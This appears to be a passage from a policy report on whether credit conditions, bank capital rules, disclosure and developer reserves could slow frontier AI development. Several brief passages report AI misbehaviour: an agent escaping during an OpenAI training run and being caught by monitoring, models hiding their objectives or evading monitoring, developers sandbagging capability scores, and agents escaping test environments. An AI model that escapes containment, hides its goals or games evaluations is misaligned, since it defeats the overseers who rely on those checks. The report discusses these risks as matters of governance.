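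On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* developed this into a proposal for a series of limits. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin points out that the company did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for breaking the rules.

Anthropic's plan provides for more inspection. In September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. He took the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require such evaluators, risk assessments and audits, and would limit how fast AI can take over building its successors. He still rejects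 a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that perplexity doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models improve by practising tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's measure of overall ability (137 to 149), so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their scores look worse to stay under a limit, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of his article, reports that he would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to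 avoid monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

The table compares a finance-driven slowdown with a full pause and with these proposals.

| | Finance-driven slowdown | Pause | 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Lenders fear losses or reach their limits | An agreement or a law | A model reaches an agreed level of capability |
| Whom it binds | Companies that need outside money, however careful they are | Every developer the agreement or law covers | Developers that volunteer, or all frontier developers if Amodei's law passes |
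| How long it lasts | Until investors are willing to pay again | Until developers meet the stated conditions | Until safeguards or monitoring are good enough |
| Who verifies it | Nobody | Inspectors, if the agreement provides for them | Evaluators inside each company, in Anthropic's plan; OpenAI names nobody |
| What developers must show before resuming | That they can repay | Whatever the agreement requires | That they can monitor and control the next models |

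This comparison is generous to the proposals, because developers had not agreed on any common limit at the start of December 2026. A credit squeeze can affect even a company that refuses to sign an agreement. But it gives that company no reason to become safer, since better safeguards would not normally help it get a loan.

OpenAI's September pause is closer to what the proposals describe. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the agent's escape, 北京商报 reports, and the company decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with stronger safeguards. But OpenAI set its own conditions, and the escape happened a month after it had announced its first pause, so even a deliberate pause can end before developers have fixed the problem.

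### How soon AI could become dangerous

In September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved agents could take over the entire internet. If he is right, a credit squeeze would come too late to help, because developers could train such agents on chips they already have, long before a shortage of new data centers slowed them down. But the squeeze could lead developers to cut their safety teams immediately.

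An unplanned slowdown is more likely to help safety if dangerous capabilities are five or ten years away. A shortage of new data centres would start to matter before those capabilities arrived, and safety teams and donors would have time to recover. Leicht doubts that this much time remains, because he argues that companies have probably already planned enough compute to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

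The effect on safety also depends on why funding tightens. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that a crash would bring more time, mainly because it would mean that today's kind of AI cannot lead to AGI. That reasoning holds if investors leave because models have stopped improving, but not if lenders have reached their limits, as some had in autumn 2026.

Models were improving faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that OpenAI's log-perplexity score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then began to fall by 0.156 a year. At the old rate, its models would take about eleven months to pass through the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, compared with about seven weeks at the new rate.

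## How would capital requirements on AI lending work?

A capital requirement is the share of its lending that a bank must fund with its owners' money, so that the owners bear the first losses. Owners expect a higher return than depositors or bondholders, so a higher requirement on AI loans would make those loans more expensive. At the levels regulators normally use, the added cost would be much smaller than the rise in AI borrowing costs in 2026. Some of the lending would also move to funds that the requirement doesn't cover. No authority appears to have applied or proposed a capital requirement aimed at AI lending.

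### From risk weight to interest rate

Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans, and the bank needs capital against the result. If the capital ratio is 8%, a $1 billion loan with a weight of 100% needs $80 million of owners' money, and one with a weight of 150% needs $120 million. Suppose owners expect a return 8 percentage points higher than the interest the bank pays on its debt. Replacing $40 million of debt with owners' money then costs the bank $3.2 million a year, which is 0.32% of the loan. In general:

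added loan rate ≈ change in risk weight × capital ratio × (cost of equity − cost of the debt it replaces)

0.5 × 8% × 8 points = 0.32 points

At a risk weight of 1,250%, a bank must fund the whole loan with its owners' money, because 12.5 × 8% = 100%. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for bank capital, chose this weight for Bitcoin and similar assets in 2022. Applied to AI loans, it would add about 7.4 points (11.5 × 8% × 8).

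The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a $45 billion campus whose owners borrow 70% of the cost and whose users pay $12.5 billion a year. It assumes that banks make the whole loan and pass on the full cost.

| Risk weight | Owners' money behind a $1 billion loan | Added loan rate | Extra interest for the campus, per year | Rise in the users' bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million | none | none | none |
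| 150% | $120 million | 0.32 points | $0.10 billion | 0.8% |
| 400% | $320 million | 1.9 points | $0.60 billion | 4.8% |
| 1,250% | $1 billion | 7.4 points | $2.3 billion | 19% |

Yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose by about two points between January and October 2026, but the hyperscalers kept building. A risk weight of 150% would add about a third of a point to the interest rate on a loan, and a regulator would need a weight of roughly 400% to add two points. A weight of 1,250% would raise the rate on a 7% loan to more than 14%, close to the 15% yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds in October, and few projects could afford that.

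These figures are based on the Basel minimum ratio of 8%, but large American banks hold more. At 13%, the move to a 150% weight would add 0.52 points. The formula may also overstate the cost, because a bank with more capital is safer and its owners may accept a lower return. That effect would be small if the requirement covered only AI loans, which are a small part of a large bank's business.

A bank that is short of capital may respond by lending less. If it has $1 billion of capital available for AI loans, it can lend $12.5 billion at a risk weight of 100% but only $8.3 billion at 150%. It could sell shares to raise more capital, but that takes time and existing shareholders usually dislike it. A modest increase in the risk weight could therefore cut lending by a third at a bank with no capital to spare, but raise the interest rate by only a third of a percentage point at a bank with plenty.

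Risk weights also have no effect on a bank limited by its leverage ratio, a simpler rule that requires capital against all assets, regardless of risk. American regulators have relaxed that rule. The minimum for the eight largest banks fell on average from 5% to 3.9% in April 2026, according to *Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026), a critique of recent cuts to bank capital. This makes risk weights more likely to limit a bank's lending, so a higher weight on AI loans would have more effect than before.

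### Tools that already exist

Basel already sets risk weights for project finance, meaning loans that a single project repays from its own income. If the loan has no credit rating, the weight is 130% before the project starts operating and 100% afterwards. It falls to 80% if the project is high-quality, which requires, among other things, a creditworthy main customer and a contract that secures its income. A data centre leased to a hyperscaler might qualify. Lowering the weight from 130% to 80% would cut the loan's interest rate by about 0.32 percentage points, as much as a new 150% weight would add to the rate on an ordinary loan.

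National rules differ. American banks must apply a 150% risk weight to some commercial construction loans unless the developer contributes at least 15% of the finished property's value. Many data-centre developers contribute more, but Hyperion's owners supplied only about 10% of its cost. The rule didn't affect Hyperion because its financing vehicle sold bonds to investors instead of borrowing from banks.

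European Union countries can make banks hold extra capital against one kind of lending, which is called a sectoral systemic risk buffer. In 2023 France introduced a 3% buffer for its largest banks' biggest exposures to heavily indebted French companies. Lending to AI companies would raise a similar concern, since a few borrowers account for much of it. A sectoral countercyclical buffer is similar, but regulators raise it during a boom and release it in a downturn so that banks can keep lending. Switzerland has used one for mortgages since 2013.

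| Tool | What it does | An existing use | Added rate on an ordinary loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk weight | Counts a loan as larger when the bank works out its capital | 150% for some American construction loans | 0.32 points |
| Sectoral systemic risk buffer | Adds capital against one kind of lending | 3% in the French case | 0.24 points |
| Sectoral countercyclical buffer | Adds capital in a boom and releases it in a slump | 2.5% for Swiss mortgages from 2022 | 0.20 points |
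| Limit on exposure to one borrower | Caps lending to a company and others closely tied to it | 25% of Tier 1 capital under Basel | None, but it can stop a loan |

Tier 1 capital is the part of a bank's capital that absorbs losses while the bank is still operating, mainly shareholders' money. A bank can lend one borrower up to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, so a bank with $200 billion of it can lend up to $50 billion. If a regulator lowered the limit to 10%, that bank could lend only $20 billion, whatever interest rate the borrower offered. A lower limit would also restrict the guarantees that helped neoclouds borrow in 2026, because a guaranteed loan can count towards the bank's limit for the guarantor.

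Some European countries are raising their general buffers, which are not specific to AI. Lithuania's countercyclical buffer will rise to 1.25% and Croatia's to 2.25% in 2027, and Cyprus planned to introduce a 1% systemic risk buffer at the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the whole financial system, kept its general buffer at 2% in autumn 2026 while listing AI among its worries, as Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports. Raising the buffer would have made mortgages and small-business loans more expensive too.

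### What happened when regulators used them

#### Swiss mortgages

In February 2013 Switzerland announced that banks would need extra capital equal to 1% of their risk-weighted domestic mortgages. It doubled the requirement the following year. For a mortgage with a risk weight of 35%, the formula predicts that the initial 1% requirement would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the interest rate.

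Basten and Koch (2015), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, studied offers from a website where several lenders could bid for the same household's mortgage, which let them separate changes in the lenders from changes in the borrowers. After capital requirements rose, banks that were short of capital or specialised in mortgages raised their rates more than other banks. Insurers, which the higher requirements didn't cover, raised their rates by about 0.09 percentage points more than the banks did.

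Exempt lenders therefore don't always undercut regulated ones. The insurers may have seen a chance to earn more once their competitors' costs rose. If banks had to charge more for AI loans, private credit funds could raise their rates too, and the rule would then slow construction slightly more than the formula implies.

The Swiss buffer also affected loans it was not meant for. Auer, Matyunina and Ongena (2022), in *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending*, found that after the buffer was introduced, banks with more mortgages increased their business lending faster, especially to small firms, but also charged those firms more. A bank facing a higher requirement on data-centre loans might likewise lend more to companies outside the rule's definition of AI, such as suppliers of power equipment or funds that lend to data centres.

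#### British banks

Between 1998 and 2007, British regulators set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, and these minimums ranged from 8% to 23%. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used changes in them to estimate how capital requirements affect lending. It compared banks that British regulators supervised with the British branches of foreign banks, whose home regulators set their capital requirements.

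When a bank's required capital ratio rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by roughly 6–8 percentage points. Foreign branches lent more when their British competitors faced higher requirements, and this leakage offset about a third of the initial effect.

This is good evidence that capital requirements can reduce lending by much more than the price formula implies. If equity costs 8 percentage points more than debt, one extra point of capital raises the cost of an ordinary loan by only 0.08 points. Banks probably cut lending because they didn't want to raise new capital.

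The estimate may not apply to AI loans, because it measures the effect of raising a bank's whole capital requirement. If AI loans are 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, raising their weight from 100% to 150% increases its total requirement by only 1%, from 8% to 8.08% of its original risk-weighted assets. The bank could meet that increase from a few weeks' profit. The study also measured leakage only to other banks, but AI companies can also borrow through bonds and private credit.

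#### American leveraged loans

Leveraged loans are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. In March 2013, American bank regulators published guidance that discouraged banks from making such loans when a borrower's debt would exceed six times its yearly earnings. Supervisors could criticise a bank that ignored the guidance, but it did not change capital requirements.

Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, followed individual loans before and after the guidance. Large, closely supervised banks cut back on risky loans mainly after regulators clarified the guidance in November 2014. This lending moved to nonbank lenders, which also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the new loans.

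In 2017 GAO, the congressional watchdog, concluded that the guidance counted as a rule that the agencies should have submitted to Congress. Regulators then applied it less strictly. Two of the three agencies withdrew from it in December 2025, arguing that it had been too restrictive and had pushed lending to firms they don't supervise.

### How a bank could fund the same data centre indirectly

Suppose a regulator sets a 150% risk weight for data-centre loans. A bank that lends $1 billion directly then needs $120 million of capital at an 8% ratio. But a private credit fund could make the loan instead, using $300 million from its investors and $700 million borrowed from the same bank. If the bank's loan to the fund is a senior claim on a securitisation, meaning the fund's investors lose their $300 million before the bank loses anything, American rules allow a risk weight as low as 20%.

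bank's capital = $700 million × 20% × 8% = $11.2 million

The data centre gets the same $1 billion, while the bank needs less than a tenth as much capital. The loan may cost more, because the fund's investors want a higher return than a bank's lenders do. But a project that would otherwise stop could still go ahead.

The bank faces less risk, which partly justifies the difference in capital and makes the leakage hard to criticise on financial-stability grounds. Kress argues that moving risk from large banks with a lot of debt to funds with less debt can be good for society if someone supervises the funds properly. The rule may have achieved the goal of reducing bank failures, but not the goal of slowing AI, because the data centre still gets built.

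Kress also doubts that higher capital requirements drive lending away from banks. American banks' share of credit to households and businesses rose between 2011 and 2016, while regulators were raising capital requirements. This is a reason not to assume that all lending would leave banks, but it is weaker evidence than the British and American studies because many other things affected banks' market share after the 2008 crisis. Those requirements also covered most of what banks do, whereas a higher requirement on AI loans alone would leave banks free to move into almost any other business.

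A regulator could try to stop the leakage by making banks look through a fund to the loans it holds. The bank would then apply the AI weight to its $700 million and need $84 million of capital. This would not affect money from insurers, pension funds or bond buyers, so Kress prefers to regulate non-bank lenders like banks when they take the same risks.

### Central banks' warnings about AI debt

Central banks have good reasons to worry about AI loans, regardless of what the models might do. According to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on the November review by the European Central Bank (ECB), the bank has compared the rapid move to debt financing with both the dot-com bubble and the American mortgage bubble, though it doesn't call AI a bubble. Loans often last longer than the chips they pay for, and chip makers lend to their own customers. If those customers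 fail, the chip makers could lose both the loans and future sales.

Hyperscalers' bonds also pay wider spreads than those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term debt. The ECB thinks investors may consider the ratings too generous. Many countries use credit ratings to set risk weights, so if an AI borrower's rating is too high, a bank lending to it holds too little capital. A higher risk weight would correct this.

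Estimates of hyperscalers' total commitments differ in what they include. Colliander reports an ECB estimate of more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments alone in mid-2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate of more than $4 trillion for debts and off-balance-sheet commitments combined. Both estimates are much larger than the roughly $1 trillion of outstanding AI debt that Hepp counted, because they include promises to buy or rent things in the future.

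The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects AI companies to need even more money in 2027. Like Warsh, it thinks their borrowing may be raising interest rates for everyone else. It worries most that trouble in one market could spread to others, because the same investors often hold AI shares, AI bonds and stakes in private credit funds.

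The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed to bet on AI, nearly collapsed in July 2026, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion, Colliander reports. A fund in that position may have to sell other investments quickly to repay its lenders, which lowers their prices for other holders. The Bank of England found only limited spillovers from the market falls of autumn 2026 but warned that a more severe shock could also affect government bonds.

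According to headlines linked in Colliander's article, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also warned that a debt-fuelled AI boom threatens world markets, and the Federal Reserve has called AI the biggest threat to the economy. In October 2025 the IMF estimated that American and European banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to non-bank financial firms. AI losses at those firms could hurt banks even if the banks had made few AI loans themselves.

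Banks' direct AI lending looks small, at least in Europe. EconoTimes reports that by June 2026 euro-area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, and that about €11 billion of this was still undrawn. The data exclude some financing that banks book outside the euro area. If the companies drew the full €24.3 billion, raising the risk weight from 100% to 150% would require about €1 billion more capital and cost about €78 million a year. Both sums are tiny compared with the hyperscalers' capital spending.

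In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB expects that if AI investments lose value, banks will suffer mostly through their links with other financial firms. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026), the ECB wants policymakers to address high borrowing and cash shortages at some of those firms. Protections against system-wide financial risks are less developed for them than for banks.

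The ECB also recommends that countries keep their existing bank capital buffers. It argues that the buffers aren't holding back lending now and would help banks absorb losses later. Similar reasoning would support an extra buffer for AI loans, particularly loans with terms longer than the useful life of the chips backing them. But a buffer that doesn't hold back lending in good times won't slow AI development then either.

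### Regulators are lowering capital requirements

In March 2026, American regulators proposed changes that would reduce required capital at the largest banks by nearly $88 billion, or 4.8%. Requirements would fall by 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. The largest banks' capital ratio would fall from 13.4% to about 12.9%, according to Kress, who opposes the plan.

Regulators consider 12.9% to be within an "optimal range". Kress replies that the research they cite includes estimates as high as 31%, and that they provide no good evidence that lower requirements increase lending. He expects banks to pay much of the freed-up money to shareholders instead of lending it. The largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

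The cut is large compared with anything a modest AI charge would do. Suppose banks held all of the $250 billion of project and data-centre finance that Hepp counted, and a regulator raised its risk weight from 100% to 150%:

extra capital = $250 billion × 0.5 × 12.9% ≈ $16 billion

The proposals would free more than five times as much capital, so banks could meet an AI charge and still have more room to lend than before.

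They might also encourage banks to fund AI indirectly. According to experts cited in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026), lower minimum risk weights for some securitisations and corporate loans would make private credit assets more attractive for banks to finance or hold. In the example above, cutting the minimum weight on the bank's senior claim from 20% to 15% would reduce the required capital from $11.2 million to $8.4 million.

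Britain is also loosening capital requirements, but more cautiously. In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that, on the day the committee published its warning about AI financing, it announced that regulators would consult on lower requirements for major banks' domestic lending. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates its wider reforms could allow £175 billion of extra lending. But the committee warned, "Reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability."

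Australia's regulator, APRA, decided in December 2026 to lower capital requirements for infrastructure loans and some corporate loans (Cueto 2026, *APRA eases bank capital rules for key lending*). When APRA proposed the changes, it expected them to begin in April 2027 (Martin 2026, *APRA proposes lower risk weights to unlock bank lending capacity*). If the new rules count data centres as infrastructure, they could make AI loans cheaper.

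A regulator could lower general capital requirements and still raise the one for AI loans. British and European officials already accept the idea of requiring extra capital where risks build up, and requiring it for chip-backed loans would be consistent with their warnings. But American regulators have just argued that strict rules push lending out of banks, so they seem unlikely to add a new rule that could have that effect.

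### Why loan losses don't track danger

A bank's expected loss on a loan depends on how likely the borrower is to default and how much the bank would recover:

expected loss = amount owed × probability of default × share lost after default

This formula doesn't measure whether a model could attack a power grid or help someone make a biological weapon. The bank loses money only if the borrower can't repay the loan, however much harm the model does to others.

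Risk weights could discourage lending to a harmless company more than to a frontier developer, because they depend on the borrower's credit risk and not on how it uses the loan. Under the Basel rules, a bank can use a weight of 20% for a company with a very high credit rating, such as Google's parent, Alphabet, and 150% for one with a low rating. The bank would need $16 million of capital to lend Alphabet $1 billion to train a frontier model, and $120 million to lend the same amount to a low-rated neocloud that runs harmless software for hospitals. If regulators raised the weight for all AI borrowers by half, the requirement for the neocloud's loan would still be seven and a half times as high as for Alphabet's.

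The abilities that make a model dangerous can also make a loan to its developer safer. A model that writes excellent software may also be good at hacking, and customers will pay for the software, so its developer earns more and is less likely to default. Suppose a careful rival stops training for three months to fix a safety problem, loses customers and misses a revenue target in its loan agreement. Its lender would have reason to consider the loan riskier. If capital requirements followed that judgement, the pause would raise the rival's borrowing costs.

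Capital requirements are also badly timed for slowing AI development. Basel's risk weight for project finance is highest during construction, when a data centre has no working chips and can't train anything. The weight falls once the site is operating and earning enough, because the lender is more likely to be repaid. By then the developer may be using the site to train its most capable model. The capital requirement ends when the developer repays the loan, although the chips can keep running.

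A regulator could instead set risk weights according to how dangerous the borrower's AI work is. It might use 100% for a data centre that only runs approved models and 1,250% for one that trains models without adequate safeguards. The regulator would need to know what each model can do and what the borrower does with its chips, which may change from one day to the next. Bank supervisors don't normally test AI models, and an agency that could do so reliably might as well set safety conditions for the developer directly. The risk weights also wouldn't affect any developer that doesn't borrow from banks.

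Dangerous models do threaten banks in one way. The Bank of England warns that more capable AI agents are increasing the risk of cyberattacks and other disruption across the financial system, and that recent incidents have shown how hard they are to control. This is a good reason for every bank to improve its security and perhaps hold more capital. But it doesn't justify a higher risk weight on loans to AI developers, because a cyberattack could cost a bank just as much if it had never lent to the company whose model carried it out.

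## What could disclosure and capital rules for AI companies do?

Bank capital rules affect only developers that borrow from banks, so some reformers want financial rules for AI companies themselves. Disclosure rules would make the companies reveal more about their debts and the dangers they pose, while capital and insurance rules would make them set money aside for harm they might cause. Most of these proposals would put a price on part of the risk without slowing development much. Banning chip makers and cloud companies from investing in their own customers would slow some developers more.

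### What listed companies must reveal

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then report every quarter. It must describe its main risks, the lawsuits against it and the cash it will need for contracts it has signed. It must also explain off-balance-sheet obligations, such as guarantees, that could significantly affect its finances. Until 2021, companies also had to list their contractual obligations in a standard table. The SEC dropped that requirement, which makes companies harder to compare.

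The duty covers only material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so:

shareholders' expected loss = probability × the smaller of the total harm and the company's value

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company worth $1.5 trillion releases a model that causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $15 billion. Securities law protects the shareholders. Other people can read the company's disclosures, but the law doesn't require the company to write them with those readers' needs in mind.

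Large companies can leave more out of their disclosures to investors. A failed safety test that matters to Anthropic's investors may not be material to Google's parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish a prospectus. A California law, SB 53, fills part of this gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

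A company may sell shares in a dangerous business if it describes the dangers honestly, because the SEC doesn't judge whether a business is safe. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator had approved its shares or checked the document's accuracy.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the section fills 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250.

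Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a less familiar warning about the company's own use of AI. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could damage that work or the training of later models. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become worse at measuring how well they follow its intentions.

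The list also includes a shortage of compute. Ortutay notes that if Anthropic can't get enough, it may be unable to train models that keep up with its competitors'. Investors therefore read that moving either too fast or too slowly could hurt the company.

The filing also provided numbers that outsiders could previously only estimate. The first version left the total for Anthropic's compute commitments blank, and Mowshowitz estimated it at roughly $800 billion from the rest of the filing. In an amendment a week later, the company reported a total almost $100 billion higher. That total included $121.3 billion for Google's cloud business, up from $114.5 billion in the first version.

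According to Rijo, Anthropic said in the same amendment that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and crossing it would bring extra safety requirements.

Anthropic set those requirements itself. It describes the policy as voluntary in *voluntary commitments* and has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions included a commitment to pause development. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitments to pause with published safety plans and risk reports. An investor who read about the threshold had no reason to expect Anthropic to stop training when it reached it.

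Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes from it that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts harm to other people only when that harm might cost Anthropic money. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills.

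### Would more disclosure slow scaling?

Disclosure could raise a developer's funding costs if investors disliked what they read. Anthropic's investors read 93 pages of warnings but still bought shares on a record scale. If the warnings had cut the share price by 10%, the company would have raised about $12 billion less, which is roughly the cost of 0.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, but even investors who believe him have a reason to ignore that risk, because they can't protect their money from it by buying shares in other companies. Smaller disasters do affect AI companies' share prices. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats a model going rogue as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower deployment.

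Disclosure rules have more force because investors can sue. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus was false or misleading about something material, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, and its shares fell from $83 to $58 when the failure became public. Buyers of the $93.5 billion of shares in the offering could claim up to about $28 billion, less any part of the fall that had another cause.

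But companies face this liability for misleading investors, not for building something dangerous. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, about 0.3% of its revenue that year, to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. Liability can also make companies promise less, because a vague safety policy is harder to break than a precise one. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic warns its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

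Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's disclosures can do little, because the founders hold most of the votes. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports the company's warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors.

Studies of disclosure rules in other industries are more encouraging. Since 2010, American law has required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these mines with others and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. From 2013, Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and Benedikt Downar and colleagues estimated in 2021 that these companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with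 similar European firms.

Both rules cover things that people can count in the same way at every company. AI developers have no agreed way to measure danger, so a long list of possible disasters gives investors little basis for comparing developers. A required count of incidents, such as agents escaping their test environments, would be closer to the mining rule. If it worked as well, it would make development somewhat safer but would barely slow it.

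Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. It would cover who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. There is a legal basis for something similar because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the people it affects as well as its shareholders. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have done so. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts more than its results.

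### Revealing AI debt

Listed companies must already reveal some hidden obligations, such as Meta's guarantee for its Hyperion campus. The public learns less about who lent the money, because special purpose vehicles usually sell their bonds privately. Much of the money in private credit comes from pension funds and life insurers, so savers may be lending to AI companies without knowing it.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a report from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, sets out laws that Congress could pass after a crash. One would make the terms of every data-centre financing public. Others would ban large debt deals that conceal the source of the money, and would stop listed companies from moving debt out of their financial disclosures. Ramzanali cites an estimate that special purpose vehicles hold at least $120 billion of debt that technology companies don't show on their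 books. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged the Hyperion accounting as an especially important judgement before approving it.

These rules might not make borrowing more expensive for the richest companies. Meta would have paid less interest on Hyperion's debt if it had borrowed the money directly, but its long-term debt, which was $59 billion in 2025, would have been almost 50% higher, which might have hurt its credit rating. The rules would help regulators more, by showing them which insurers and funds depend on the same few tenants. They would also help lenders price AI debt, but they wouldn't require anyone to test a model.

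### Making developers hold capital

Some people with a banking background want developers to hold capital in proportion to the risk that a model will pursue goals its developer didn't intend (misalignment). They argue that developers' own safety researchers, whose pay often includes company shares, have mixed motives. If riskier models required larger reserves, shareholders would have a reason to want safer models.

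An ordinary bank capital rule would have almost no effect on a company like Anthropic, which already gets most of its funding from shares and from notes that convert into shares. To have a larger effect, the rule would have to make developers set aside cash that they can't spend. One version sets this reserve as a percentage of a model's revenue. The table applies it to Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year.

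| Kind of model | Reserve | If it earned all of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with formal proofs covering more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% | $0.7–2 billion |
| General, after standard and outside safety tests | 5–10% | $3.4–6.8 billion |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $14–24 billion |

Even a $24 billion reserve would be less than a tenth of the cash Anthropic had after its offering. If the reserve earned 8 percentage points less than the money could earn elsewhere, it would cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion a year, or 3% of revenue. That cost would be a greater burden for a developer with less money.

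Revenue is also a bad measure of danger. A model that a developer uses only for its own research earns nothing, so it would require no reserve, even if it were the most capable model available. Critics add that banks hold capital because their failures spread financial losses to others, whereas the worst harms from AI are not financial. Supporters reply that the financial cost is the part policymakers can control most easily. At these percentages, the reserve would add a small cost to taking risks and slow only developers that are short of cash.

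### Bank-style rules that don't involve money

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the structure of bank regulation but replaces capital with safety controls. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. Developers would have to isolate higher-risk models more strongly from networks, give them fewer software tools, submit them to more independent audits and deploy them more slowly.

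Three measures would determine how strict the controls are. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with 10²⁷ operations of training compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.1 scores 8 × 10²⁵. If the developer connects the model to more of the company's systems and reach rises to 0.5, the score is five times as high, although the model hasn't changed.

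Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access, added up over all testers

Mehta's provisional access weights run from 0.2 for testers who can only send the model questions to 1.0 for those who can examine its internals. If outsiders with an independence weight of 1 spent 1,000 hours asking questions, they would contribute 200 weighted hours, compared with 1,000 if they had full access. Developers would therefore gain by giving independent testers fuller access.

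The Alignment Robustness Score, which also ranges from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. A low score leads to stricter controls.

Mehta also finds equivalents for five other parts of Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis.

| Rule for banks | Version for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Capital that depends on risk | Controls that depend on the three measures |
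| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for developers whose failure could affect the whole sector |
| Buffers that rise in a credit boom | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly |
| Public reports on risk | Public reports on compute, safety tests and incidents |
| Plans for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at central banks | A government unit that can check developers' claims |

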